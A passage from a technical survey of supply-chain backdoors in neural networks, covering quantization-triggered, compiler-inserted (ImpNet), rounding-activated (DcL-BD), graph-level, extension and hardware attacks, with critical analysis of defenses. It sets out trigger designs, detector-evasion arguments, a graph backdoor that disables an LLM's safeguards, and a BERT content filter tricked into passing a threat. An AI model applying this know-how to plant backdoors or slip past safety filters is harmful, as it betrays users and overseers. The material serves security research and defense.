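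Adding noise did not remove Hong and colleagues' backdoors, which still succeeded about 99% of the time. Retraining the whole network on a small set of clean images removed them. However, people often quantize a downloaded model because they lack the computing power to train one, and they may not have suitable data either.

Newer defenses try to repair the quantized model more selectively. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) uses task arithmetic, which adds or removes behaviors by adding or subtracting differences between sets of weights. *ReQOR* gives each full-precision layer and its quantized counterpart the same input and records how their outputs differ on harmless prompts. It then adds a correction that restores the full-precision result along the directions in which the outputs differ most. The defender does not need to know whether the model was attacked or how.

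Seo and colleagues tested the defense *ReQOR* on four models of up to about three billion parameters. In one experiment on Gemma 2, quantization made the attacked model comply with 91.7% of harmful requests. QuantGuard, an earlier defense, reduced this to 63.0%, and *ReQOR* reduced it to zero. A compact version of the correction needed only about 3.2% more memory but was less thorough in some tests. *ReQOR* also worked against the attack that plants very large weights, which largely defeated the earlier defenses.

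These are good results, but if the full-precision model also has a backdoor, the correction will preserve it. The defender also needs the full-precision weights, which someone who downloads only a GGUF file may not have.

### Would checking the quantized model be enough?

Tian and colleagues recommended testing a model in the form in which it will run. They supported this with MNTD, a detector trained on thousands of examples to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. It scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on their three quantized CIFAR-10 networks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. They could not easily run their other detector, Neural Cleanse, on these networks because it needs gradients, which rounding destroys. Their evidence that such testing works on quantized networks therefore comes from one detector and one image dataset.

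Ma and colleagues got worse detection results on the quantized models from their own attack. The detectors MNTD and ABS both missed the backdoor, and the researchers attribute MNTD's failure to the different range of logits in an 8-bit model. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that changes every image's label to the same class, flagged only four of the nine quantized models. STRIP, which alters an input repeatedly and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant, detected the backdoor. But when the researchers made the trigger work only on images from certain classes, all four detectors failed, while the attack still succeeded 97.5% of the time.

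Testing the quantized model is still better than testing only the original, because it gives a detector some misbehavior to find. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) treats the weakness of existing detectors on compressed models as a separate problem. Better detectors could reduce that problem, but the time that testing takes is harder to avoid. A full-precision model can have many quantized versions, each of which needs its own test, and a PC may run a version built for a phone very slowly. On the computer that Ma and colleagues used, an 8-bit TensorFlow Lite model took about six seconds to classify one image, so they had to write an emulator to make their experiments practical.

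The language model attacks should be easier to catch, since they work without a trigger in the input. If three-quarters of a model's answers mention McDonald's, a tester will notice within minutes. Insecure code is less obvious, so a tester has to scan the quantized model's output for it. An attacker could also choose a subtler goal; *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers misbehavior that looks like the natural limitations of a small model and keeps its standard quality scores within acceptable bounds. Egashira and colleagues recommended that users and model-sharing sites test quantized versions, and wrote in 2024 that such sites did not.

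Even a perfect test of the quantized weights would miss backdoors added or activated later. If a compiler processes the model afterward, it can insert a backdoor or activate an existing one through its rounding. Someone can also patch a backdoor into the finished file.

### Changing a model after deployment

*DeepPayload* (2021) describes an attack on compiled models inside mobile apps. The attacker extracts the model, reconstructs enough of its structure to edit it, and adds a conditional branch made of a small trigger detector and a few extra operations. The app receives the original model's answer unless the detector finds the trigger, in which case it receives the attacker's. The original network needs no retraining. The customer in *BadNets* would have noticed such an addition, but an app's users don't normally see the computation graph.

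In tests on five models with real-world samples collected from 30 people, the backdoor worked 93.5% of the time. It added less than 2 milliseconds of delay and reduced accuracy by no more than 1.4%, changes a user would be unlikely to notice. But the attack does change the file, so comparing it with the developer's original would reveal that someone had edited it, even if the comparison did not show what the new operations did. The study also examined real apps from Google Play that contained neural networks.

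*Subnet Replacement* (2021) avoids that comparison by changing the deployed model in the device's memory. The attacker overwrites the weights of a narrow part of the network with those of a small malicious network prepared in advance. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its exact weights, and the computation graph stays the same. A follow-up, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), extended the attack to triggers in the physical world. The attacker also needs write access to the device's memory, a much stronger requirement than publishing a model and waiting for someone to quantize it. But the packaged file can remain clean, so a defender would have to check the weights in memory while the model runs.

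## 2022 to 2024: a malicious neural network compiler

Clifford and colleagues, at Cambridge, Oxford and Imperial College London, first described ImpNet, an attack using a malicious copy of TVM, in an October 2022 preprint. They published a revised account in 2024. Ross Anderson, one of the researchers, described the attack in Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* as Thompson's attack applied to machine learning. A few days after the preprint, Schneier (2022) relayed Anderson's explanation to a wider audience in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*.

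### Three ways to reach a victim

An attacker using ImpNet must control the compiler, or at least the part that generates code for one kind of hardware. Clifford and colleagues considered three ways such an attacker could reach a victim.

In the first scenario, the attacker compiles and publishes a model, which the victim downloads and runs. The attacker could just as easily publish a model with a backdoor in its weights, but ImpNet leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged and is harder to find.

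In the second, the victim downloads the compiler as a binary and never checks that it matches the published source code. The researchers expected this to work on most users, because modern compilers are complex and a separate team often manages them. The compiler then adds the backdoor to every suitable model it processes. If the developers become suspicious and retrain their model from scratch, the same compiler adds the backdoor again.

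A compiler binary can be corrupted even when the compiler project is not. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used one altered copy of strip, a small utility that trims finished binaries, to put backdoors in almost every binary of a Linux installer.

In the third, the attacker contributes code to an honest compiler project. The contribution might be a backend for hardware the compiler does not yet support, or an optimization pass, a step that rewrites the model to make it faster. The code does what its author promises and also inserts the backdoor. Whether this works depends on how the project's maintainers review contributions. Some may read every line, while others may only check that the code runs correctly, or may accept components without source code.

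ImpNet has no equivalent of Thompson's self-reproducing code. It doesn't need one to infect models, since TVM compiles neural networks and not itself.

### A detector and a switch

The altered computation graph still contains the whole original model. Beside it, the malicious compiler adds a detector that checks the input for the trigger and produces a number *q*, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. A few more operations combine the original model's output with a fixed output that the attacker has chosen:

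final output = (1 − *q*) × original output + *q* × attacker's output

For example, an image classifier might give a photograph logits of 6.2 for "cat" and 1.1 for "lion", while the attacker's output is 0 for "cat" and 10 for "lion". Without the trigger, *q* is 0 and the logits remain 6.2 and 1.1. With the trigger, *q* is 1, the attacker's output replaces the original logits, and the model predicts "lion". Multiplying a number by 1 and adding 0 involves no rounding, so clean inputs get exactly the same scores as before. The multiplication also selects between the two outputs without any visible "if" in the program.

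The networks in *BadNets* learned their triggers only approximately. A compiler can generate any computation, so ImpNet's detector is an exact rule, written as ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's weights. The compiler must identify what kind of model it is compiling, because a detector for images is useless in a model that processes text. Light Blue Touchpaper describes this step as the trick that makes the attack possible.

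*DeepPayload* had added a similar branch to finished apps, so comparing an altered app with the developer's original would reveal it. With ImpNet, the developer's own compiled file already contains the backdoor, so this comparison would show no difference.

Clifford and colleagues inserted the extra operations into the graph IR by changing one of TVM's top-level Python functions. TVM then optimized and lowered these operations with the rest of the model. The researchers compiled the model ahead of time, which leaves no readable graph in the finished product, and the effect on speed was negligible. They did not disguise the change to the compiler, although they noted that an attacker might hide it inside an existing optimization pass. Python code usually reaches users as readable text, so a user of this compiler could have found the change by opening the right file. An attacker who wanted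 to hide the change in a compiler binary would have to put it outside the Python code.

The demonstration also does not fully cover the third scenario. TVM lowers a model to the operator IR before a hardware backend receives it, so a malicious backend would have to insert its code at that level. The researchers tried this only with a second version of ImpNet, which did not work.

That version replaces the switch with a race. Two threads run in parallel and write to the same output memory, so whichever finishes last determines the answer. One thread runs the original model. The other checks for the trigger and, if it finds it, waits for the first to finish before writing the attacker's output. Someone reading the program would find no operation that chooses between two outputs. But TVM's ahead-of-time code generator turned the parallel loop into a serial one, so the threads never ran at the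 same time. The researchers saw no reason in principle why the idea should fail. However, their design created the delay by running the main model twice, so someone who timed the program might notice that a few inputs took much longer than the rest.

### A trigger made of repetitions

ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repetitions. The attacker chooses a mask, a sequence of ones and zeros, and the detector looks for a stretch of the input in which the same value appears wherever the mask has a one and nowhere that it has a zero. The researchers' 2024 poster illustrates this with the mask 1001001:

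| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | and | it | works | and | is | versatile | and |

More formally, let the input be *x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*ₙ and the mask *s*₁, *s*₂, ..., *s*ₘ, with *m* much smaller than *n*. The trigger is present if there is some value *A* and some starting offset *d* such that, for every *i* from 1 to *m*,

*x*ᵢ₊𝒹 = *A* if *s*ᵢ = 1, and *x*ᵢ₊𝒹 ≠ *A* if *s*ᵢ = 0.

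The compiler fixes the mask when it inserts the backdoor, but the attacker can choose *A* and *d* for each input. The attacker can therefore put the pattern anywhere in the input and build it from any value, choosing whatever looks natural in that text or image.

For text, Clifford and colleagues used a harmful-content filter based on BERT, a widely used language model that divides text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). The filter correctly flagged a made-up threat to blow up buses and trains. The researchers then added one comma before an "and", which lengthened the gap between two "and"s by one token and completed the pattern. The filter passed the text as harmless.

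Writing a sentence with the right spacing takes some skill, so the researchers showed that the same backdoored model also responded to invisible characters, which turned the words around them into "unknown" tokens at the required positions. The invisible characters work in any existing text, but they are easier to catch because they are unusual and a filter can look for them.

For images, the mask covers a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in each of the three color channels. The attacker finds a patch that is almost uniform in color, sets some pixels to exactly the average value and shifts others by one step, a difference too small to see. In one example, the patch was on a cat's front foot, and the model classified the original photograph as a tabby cat and the altered one as a lion.

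### What 22 and 300 bits mean

Clifford and colleagues called ImpNet "blackbox-undetectable", meaning that nobody could find the backdoor by feeding inputs to the model and studying the outputs. They supported this claim by calculating the entropy of its triggers, which measures how hard they are to guess. A trigger with *E* bits of entropy is one of 2ᴱ equally likely possibilities.

The example text contains eight "and"s and therefore seven gaps, each between one and nine tokens long. That allows

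9⁷ = 4,782,969 patterns, and log₂(9⁷) = 7 × log₂ 9 ≈ 22.2 bits.

The calculation assumes that the attacker never puts two "and"s next to each other and chooses each gap's length from one to nine with equal probability. It also assumes that the defender knows the style of trigger, the number of gaps and the maximum gap length. Trying the patterns one by one would then take about 2.4 million attempts on average, or 40 minutes at 1,000 texts a second. The researchers wrote only that 22 bits would hold off a "casual defender". An attacker could use a longer trigger, since each additional gap multiplies the number of patterns by nine. Twenty gaps would give about 63 bits, but a longer pattern is harder to work into a natural sentence.

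In practice, defenders would know much less, and most would test the model on ordinary text. The researchers searched all of Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. The entropy figure measures only how hard the pattern is to guess, so this search adds separate evidence about how often it occurs. Eight "and"s so close together are rare in normal prose, whatever the gaps between them. Because the detector accepts any repeated token, an accidental match is somewhat more likely than a search for "and" alone would suggest.

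A tester could not realistically find the image trigger by guessing. Each of the 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 positions in the mask is either a one or a zero, so if the attacker chooses them all at random, the trigger has 300 bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. The patch can be anywhere in the image, so a single test image can try many patterns at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 215 × 215 = 46,225 possible patch positions, but testing them all at once shortens the search by only about 16 of the 300 bits.

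Both figures apply only to a tester who guesses the trigger. The detector has to contain the mask in some form, so anyone who finds the detector in the compiled model can work out the trigger from its code.

### A perfect score

ImpNet had an attack success rate of 100% and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The researchers compared these results with those from other papers, including *BadNets* and the quantization attack by Ma and colleagues. Two other attacks on image models had also reached 100% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

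Clifford and colleagues advised some caution about their comparison, because the papers used different models, datasets and styles of trigger. The comparison also contains at least one mistake, since the average success rate listed for an attack on text models, 90.2%, is below the listed range of 94.7% to 98.0%.

Success rates mean something different for ImpNet than for trained backdoors, where they measure how well the network learned the trigger. ImpNet's detector compares numbers exactly, so its success rate is 100% by design, as long as the compiler generates the code correctly. This rate applies to inputs that reach the model exactly as the attacker prepared them. A camera would not preserve differences of a single color step, so ImpNet's image trigger, unlike the Post-it in *BadNets*, could hardly work on a physical sign.

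### Looking for the backdoor in the machine code

The researchers also inspected a compiled BERT model with Ghidra, a US National Security Agency tool that translates machine code into readable code. They found no difference from a clean version at the top level, but a lower-level function called three additional functions to check for the trigger. The additional functions added about 600 lines to that function's 12,000, and the whole model had tens of thousands of lines.

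The names of the three functions were more revealing than their size. They contained words such as "sliding_window", "equal_all" and "any", which suggest a search for an exact pattern, an unusual operation in a language model. An attacker who distributes a precompiled model can rename the functions. The binary already contained 114 functions with meaningless names assigned by Ghidra, so three more would not stand out. Clifford and colleagues considered renaming impossible in the other two scenarios, although an attacker who controls the compiler could presumably make it generate less revealing names.

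In 2022 the researchers called detection from the compiled model "intractable". In their 2024 poster they called it "very difficult", and they came to accept that someone who already knows the precise attack could detect the backdoor. The Ghidra inspection doesn't show how well an outsider would do, because the researchers knew what they had inserted and where. A fairer test would be to give analysts several binaries, some clean and some backdoored, without telling them which were which.

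### The defenses

Clifford and colleagues relied mostly on argument rather than experiment when they assessed existing defenses, proposed new ones, and suggested how an attacker might respond. The only attacker response they demonstrated was to tokenization, the step that divides text into tokens before the model receives it. An attacker who knows how the tokenizer works can design text that contains the pattern after tokenization, as both of their text examples did.

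Most published defenses examine the training data, the weights or the source model. They can catch a backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, but ImpNet leaves all three clean, so its attacker does not have to evade them. A defender could instead try to reconstruct the trigger from the compiled model's behavior, but such methods usually refine a guess step by step. A detector that requires an exact match does not react to a nearly correct pattern, so these methods get no feedback for improving the guess.

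Metamorphic testing finds compiler bugs by changing a model in ways that should not affect its outputs, compiling both versions and comparing the results. It catches a compiler that miscalculates on ordinary inputs, but a model backdoored by ImpNet handles those inputs correctly, so the test would show no discrepancy unless one of them happened to contain the trigger.

Altering every input before it reaches the model is more promising. Random noise changes the exact pixel values on which the image trigger depends, which could disable ImpNet as built. JPEG compression may do the same, because it discards fine detail. In 2022 the researchers described the trigger as "very robust" against preprocessing, arguing that an attacker could predict the change and prepare for it. An attacker can't predict random noise, and by 2024 the researchers listed it as a partial mitigation. Noise also degrades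 clean images, so it reduces accuracy somewhat.

An attacker could respond with a trigger that tolerates errors. Error-correcting codes, which reconstruct damaged messages, could allow the detector to recognize a pattern despite noise. Hiding the trigger in the image's lower frequencies, which JPEG mostly preserves, might help it survive compression. Both ideas are plausible and use established engineering, but the researchers left them for future work. A more tolerant detector would also accept more patterns, making the trigger somewhat easier to find by chance.

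A defender can instead run the model twice, once on the original input and once on a noisy copy. If the answers differ completely, the original probably contained a trigger. Accuracy does not suffer, since the defender can use the answer to the original whenever the two agree. This takes twice the computing time or twice the hardware, which the researchers thought might be acceptable where safety is critical but not on smartphones. The two runs must also be entirely separate. If a developer compiled them together for efficiency, a malicious compiler could place its detector before the noise and control both answers. A trigger that survives noise would defeat this check too.

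Neither method transfers easily to text. Adding a little noise to a word does not produce a slightly different word, so a defender would have to rephrase the text or change its punctuation while keeping its meaning. Removing unusual characters would be simple but would stop only the version of the trigger that uses them.

Some defenses monitor the outputs of individual layers while the model runs and raise an alarm if those outputs don't fit together in the usual way. Clifford and colleagues suggested that an attacker could scramble every layer's output whenever the trigger was present, so that the input would merely look unfamiliar. They did not build this either. A cautious system might withhold its answer to an unfamiliar input, and the attacker would then cause a refusal instead of the chosen output.

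An audit of the compiler's source code can catch malicious code that someone contributes to an honest project. Automatic tools would probably not help, because they look for known kinds of mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and ImpNet's code contains none. A person would have to read the code line by line and understand its purpose to see that it does something unwanted, and few projects review code that thoroughly. An attacker could also hide the code by spreading it through a long, legitimate optimization pass. Auditing the source doesn't protect someone who downloads a precompiled model.

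The last proposal was to compile each layer separately and connect the layers only when the model runs. The compiler would then never process the model's input and final output together, so it could not build a path between them. This would stop ImpNet in its present form. A modified version could copy the trigger into an unimportant part of each layer's output, where the next layer's detector would find it. Nobody has shown that this works, and it seems much harder than the original attack because each layer changes the size and meaning of the data.

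Using a different compiler for each layer would force the attacker to corrupt all of them to control the model's output. The researchers still advised against it, because each additional compiler is another program to attack, and a single corrupted one can do damage without controlling the output. If the model steers a car, scrambling its first layer may be enough to cause a crash. Separate compilation would also prevent operator fusion across layers, losing some of the speed gained by compiling.

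Digital signatures, often proposed for protecting models, do not stop a malicious compiler. A signature proves that a file came from a particular developer, but a developer with a corrupted compiler would sign the backdoored model in good faith. The researchers concluded that only provenance for the whole process, along with compilers proven correct, would be reliable. They urged users in safety-critical fields to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify. They also asked compiler teams to watch their source code more closely, even if that meant supporting fewer kinds of hardware.

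### How undetectable is it?

The claim holds best for images. ImpNet's image trigger is hard to guess because the input must match it exactly, but this also lets a defender disrupt it without knowing what it is. The text trigger is more robust in use but much easier to guess.

The claim also covers only testing from outside. The researchers' map of the machine learning pipeline shows several points where a defender could find ImpNet, including the compiler's source code and its graph IR.

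Cryptographers use "undetectable" in a stricter sense. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of networks so that backdoored and honest models have almost the same statistical distribution. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which kind a given model was. Their attack differs from ImpNet in that the backdoor gives the trainer pairs of very different inputs with unusually similar outputs. ImpNet has no such proof of undetectability and relies on the defender not looking in the right place, or not recognizing 600 lines among tens of thousands.

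### Later attacks on the toolchain

No independent replication of ImpNet appears to have been published, so the evidence that it works comes from the team that designed it. The mechanism is simple enough that this is not a serious reason to doubt that it works, but the claims about how hard it is to detect would benefit more from replication. When Chen and colleagues studied compiler backdoors in 2025, they examined official compilers rather than malicious ones.

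Other researchers have built the same combination of detector and switch without a compiler. *ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor placed directly in a language model's computation graph. When a prompt begins with the trigger phrase, the added operations disable the model's safeguards. The attack worked on versions of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 in ONNX, a common file format for graphs, with a success rate above 60%. In *persistent backdoors*, the security company HiddenLayer converted an image classifier with a graph backdoor from PyTorch to ONNX and confirmed that the backdoor's logic was still there. An uncompromised converter preserves such a backdoor because it translates whatever the graph contains.

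These backdoors are visible in the graph, but reviewers can miss them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers spotted an added part of a graph. The survey recommends automatically comparing the exported graph with the intended one. This comparison would not detect ImpNet if the compiler produced only machine code.

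The same survey reports that compiler-level backdoors have already turned up in public models, but its evidence is weak and does not confirm that a neural network compiler has inserted a backdoor outside a laboratory. The survey relies on a scanner from the company Protect AI, which flagged models on Hugging Face for "architectural backdoors". In one passage, Childress and colleagues call these the first confirmed examples of insertion by a compiler or export tool. In another, they write that no public analysis has shown that the suspicious branches can be triggered, so they treat them as suspicious rather than confirmed. The second reading is safer. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, which explains the warning, says that a backdoor of this kind is typically a parallel path from a model's input to its output, but does not mention who added the path or at what stage.

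The closest successor to ImpNet's third scenario is *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026), which presents a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime. ONNX Runtime and similar tools let outside developers add optimizers and hardware support, because no single project can support every chip. The attacker publishes the extension in a public package collection, perhaps under a name that resembles a popular one, so the compiler's maintainers don't have to accept any code. Users then install it to make their models faster.

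The extension mainly targets training, where it has access to more than ImpNet does. An accomplice adds a single poisoned image to the training data, marked with a signal that people can't see. One image would normally be far too few to create a backdoor, but when the extension detects the signal, it strengthens the image's effect on the weights and repeats it in later training steps. The attack success rate exceeded 97% on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections. The backdoor stays in the finished model's weights even if the victim removes the extension. Another version of the extension alters the logits of a clean model in use, which is closer to what ImpNet does.

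Five malware scanners did not flag the extension. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rules for this kind of attack, so better rules might help. What an extension can do also depends on the tool that loads it. ONNX Runtime gives extensions wide access during training, whereas a TensorRT plugin receives only the data for its own operation. Limiting every extension in this way would restrict what a malicious one could do, but it would make the toolchain slower or less flexible.

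Two further attacks put the malicious logic in the chip, where even a perfect check of the compiled model would not find it. In *Evil from Within* (2023), a modified commercial accelerator detects a particular traffic sign model and replaces a few of its weights during processing, while the model itself and all the software remain clean. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the attack between the model and the chip. A few altered neurons in the model respond strongly to the trigger without changing the model's answer, and a circuit in the chip monitors those neurons and forces the wrong classification.

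## 2025: an unmodified compiler that activates a backdoor

ImpNet and its successors require the attacker to deliver a malicious compiler, extension or chip to the victim. DcL-BD (Deep learning Compiler Backdoor), the attack in the opening CIFAR-10 case, needs only a malicious model. Chen and colleagues described it in September 2025 and tested it mainly with official copies of torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, according to Columbia Computer Science's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*.

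The attacker publishes the model, waits for a victim to compile it and put it in a product, and then feeds the product an input that contains the trigger. The quantization attacks followed a similar plan, but quantization changes a model's numbers much more than compilation does. A compiler typically changes a result only around its seventh digit, and no simple formula predicts how.

### Three kinds of equivalence

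Chen and colleagues first defined what it could mean for compilation to leave a model unchanged. Let *M* be the source model and *C* the compiled model. For an input *x*, each produces a list of scores, and argmax picks the class with the highest score.

- Semantic equivalence: *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: argmax *M*(*x*) = argmax *C*(*x*) for every possible input.
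- Observable decision equivalence: argmax *M*(*x*) = argmax *C*(*x*) for every input in a finite sample.

If the source model gives "cat" a score of 2.000000 and the compiled model gives it 2.000001, the models are not semantically equivalent, but they can still be decision equivalent if they always choose the same label. Testing can establish only observable equivalence, meaning that the models agree on the inputs tested, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

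In a preliminary study, the researchers compiled three honestly trained image classifiers with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. For each combination of model, compiler and hardware, they compared the source and compiled models on 100 random test images. The scores differed on at least one image in every combination, so none of the compilers achieved semantic equivalence. The largest deviation in each combination was between roughly 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and no prediction changed.

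The smallest of these deviations are surprisingly small for 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The researchers reported the deviations as logarithms. If those logarithms were natural rather than base 10, the deviations would range from about 0.00001 to 0.002. Either way, they are far too small to matter for most images.

A hundred images is also a small sample. If a compiler changed the prediction for 1% of images, a test on 100 images would miss this more than a third of the time. The paper's later experiments used full test sets of 10,000 images each, and even clean models' predictions sometimes changed after compilation. In the worst case, agreement was 99.94%, or about six changed predictions. Decision equivalence therefore fails occasionally without any attacker, so a handful of mismatches is weak evidence of a backdoor.

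A two-operation model, ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, which TVM reduces to 0.1*x* + 0.2, shows how such deviations arise. The original is an ordinary layer followed by batch normalization, a common step that subtracts an average and divides by the square root of a variance. TVM computes the new weight as 0.1 / √1.0 = 0.1 and the new bias as (0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 = 0.2. A computer stores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 only approximately, because none of them has a finite binary expansion. With *x* = 1 and standard 64-bit numbers, the original order of operations gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30000000000000004. Combining the constants first gives a bias of 0.19999999999999998, and adding 0.1 to that gives 0.3. The compiler has made no mistake, and the difference presumably wouldn't matter to the programmer.

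### Turning a rounding difference into a switch

The attacker has to control how both the source model and the compiled model respond to clean and triggered inputs. Only the compiled model should produce the attacker's class, and only on triggered inputs. Training the whole network directly toward this goal is difficult because the two models give almost the same scores for the same input. A compiled model also typically can't compute gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight.

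Chen and colleagues dealt with the first problem by splitting the network at its first activation function. The part before the split is simple, and the attacker can run it with and without compilation and measure the difference between the results. The attacker can then train the part after the split to treat the two results as different inputs.

The attack has three stages. The attacker first optimizes the trigger so that it pushes values in the early part of the network above any that clean images produce. Next, the attacker looks for a threshold between the values the trigger produces in the source model and those it produces in the compiled model, and subtracts it from the layer's bias, just before the activation function. Only a triggered input in the compiled model then produces a value above zero. Finally, the attacker trains the later layers to choose the attacker's class when that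 value is positive and the correct class otherwise.

Suppose a single unit's value is at most 3 on clean images, and the trigger raises it to 5.0000000 in the source model and 5.0000010 in the compiled model. If the attacker sets the threshold at 5.0000005, only images with the trigger exceed it, and only in the compiled model.

| Input | Model | Original value | After subtracting the threshold | After ReLU |
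|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Source | 3.0000000 | −2.0000005 | 0 |
| Clean | Compiled | 3.0000005 | −2.0000000 | 0 |
| With trigger | Source | 5.0000000 | −0.0000005 | 0 |
| With trigger | Compiled | 5.0000010 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |

ReLU outputs zero in the first three of the four cases. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4, the attacker's class has a logit of 1, and the later layers together multiply this unit's output by 10 million before adding it to the attacker's logit. In the first three cases, they add zero, and the model answers correctly. In the last, they add 5, which raises the attacker's logit to 6, and the model gives the attacker's answer.

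The attacker needs a threshold that separates the source and compiled values for nearly every image. Chen and colleagues first looked for one that did so at least 95% of the time, and accepted a lower share only if they found none. Although the gap is small and photographs vary widely, the design of image networks probably makes such a threshold easier to find. A unit in the first layer of a network such as VGG takes input from a window of only 3 by 3 pixels. If the trigger patch covers that whole window, the unit receives the same nine pixels whatever the rest of the photograph shows. Its value is then one constant in the source model and another in the compiled model, so a single threshold can separate the two for all images.

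Splitting the model makes the missing gradients less of an obstacle. The attacker runs the compiled early layers, records their outputs, and uses those outputs to train the later layers in the original framework. This assumes that the later layers behave about the same before and after compilation, which is reasonable because the rounding differences between the two versions should be small compared with the signal that these layers have learned to amplify.

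### Where the amplification comes from

Chen and colleagues attribute the amplification to nonlinear activation functions, but ReLU can't enlarge a difference by itself. In the toy calculation, the two triggered values were 0.0000010 apart before ReLU and 0.0000005 apart after it. ReLU did change their ratio, because it set one value to zero and left the other positive. Later layers can then multiply the positive value by a large number while the zero stays zero.

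The factor of 10 million therefore has to come from the rest of the network. Seven layers that each multiply the signal by ten would be enough, without a single enormous weight that might look suspicious. The signal can also come from many units at once, so each path needs less amplification. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mechanism to language models that generate text and describes adding up small leftover values across many dimensions in this way.

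Floating-point numbers can preserve this tiny signal because 0.0000005 has as many significant digits as 5, and only the exponent differs. The signal would disappear if the network added it to a much larger number too early, as the two 4s did when added separately to 1230 on the machine with three decimal digits. The trigger may also help by pushing a unit to a high value. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers involved, so this tends to widen the gap between the source and compiled models.

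The published experiments measure the final predictions, which leave little doubt that the switch works, but not how the signal grows from layer to layer or how large the weights along its path become. Those measurements would help a defender, because a unit that stays at zero on every clean image but has a huge effect when slightly positive could be a sign of this attack. Networks without a backdoor also contain units that are almost always zero, so inactivity alone would not be enough evidence.

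### Results on six image models

The main experiments covered six networks with 0.65 million to 21.4 million parameters. The image datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 10, 100 and 200 classes. The researchers attacked each network separately for every pairing of the three compilers and the two processors, making 36 combinations in all. The table gives each network's range over its six combinations.

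| Network and images | Accuracy of an honest model | Accuracy of the attacked source model | Attack success before compilation | Attack success after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 87.40–87.81% | 10.39–10.80% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 90.12–92.76% | 9.74–9.98% | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 76.05–76.38% | 1.26–1.45% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 72.47–72.98% | 0.97–1.05% | 99.94–99.98% |
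| ResNet34, Tiny ImageNet | 67.1% | 65.51–66.51% | 0.59–1.86% | 99.88–100% |
| ResNeXt29, Tiny ImageNet | 65.7% | 63.51–63.82% | 0.60–1.07% | 96.64–100% |

Before compilation, the success rates are close to chance, which is 10%, 1% and 0.5% for the three datasets. The paper's abstract gives the rate after compilation as 100%, but the lowest rate in the full results is 96.64%, for ResNeXt29 with torch.compile on the Intel processor.

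The attack lowers accuracy by up to about three percentage points for VGG16. A victim could notice this only by comparing the model with an honest one of the same design, and ordinary differences in training could explain a gap that size. Comparing the attacked model with its own compiled version would reveal even less, because the two agreed on between 99.91% and 100% of clean test images, much as the honest models did with their compiled versions. They agree because clean images leave the critical unit at zero in both versions.

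For comparison, the researchers also ran the four backdoor detectors on models attacked with BELT, a published method that puts an ordinary backdoor into the weights. Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP all gave the DcL-BD source models scores similar to those of clean models, while BELT's models generally looked more anomalous. This is a fair test of what a reviewer would see before deployment, but it doesn't show that the detectors would fail on the compiled models, where the trigger has an effect. STRIP is the most obvious detector to test on compiled models because it needs only predictions, which they can still provide.

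The researchers ran further tests on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, changing one condition at a time. The attack still worked with triggers of other sizes and in other positions. It succeeded more often with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, as expected if it depends on rounding. They also repeated the attack with NVIDIA's TensorRT and with a compiler based on MLIR, a widely used set of compiler components. With both, the success rate rose from about 10.7% before compilation to 100% afterward.

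The attack also worked on BERT and RoBERTa, language models that the researchers used to classify computer programs and Yelp reviews. The trigger was a harmless-looking comment in the code or sentence in the review. One trigger was a statement that the comment was personal and didn't necessarily reflect the opinions of others. Triggers don't need strange characters, because the attacker can adjust the numbers that represent their words inside the model. In all four tests, the compiled model assigned the attacker's class to 99% of triggered texts. Before compilation, the rates were 1% for programs and 18% to 19% for reviews, about the same as for models that hadn't been attacked. The tests covered only classification, so they don't show how well the attack works on a chatbot.

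### What happens without each stage

The researchers ran an ablation study on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. The results support the explanation of the mechanism.

| Stages used | Accuracy before compilation | Attack success before compilation | Attack success after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.65% | 10.80% | 100% |
| No trigger optimization | 68.83% | 66.25% | 66.25% |
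| No threshold | 87.50% | 66.48% | 66.47% |
| No training of the later layers | 37.59% | 7.64% | 6.70% |
| Only training of the later layers | 86.17% | 62.09% | 62.10% |

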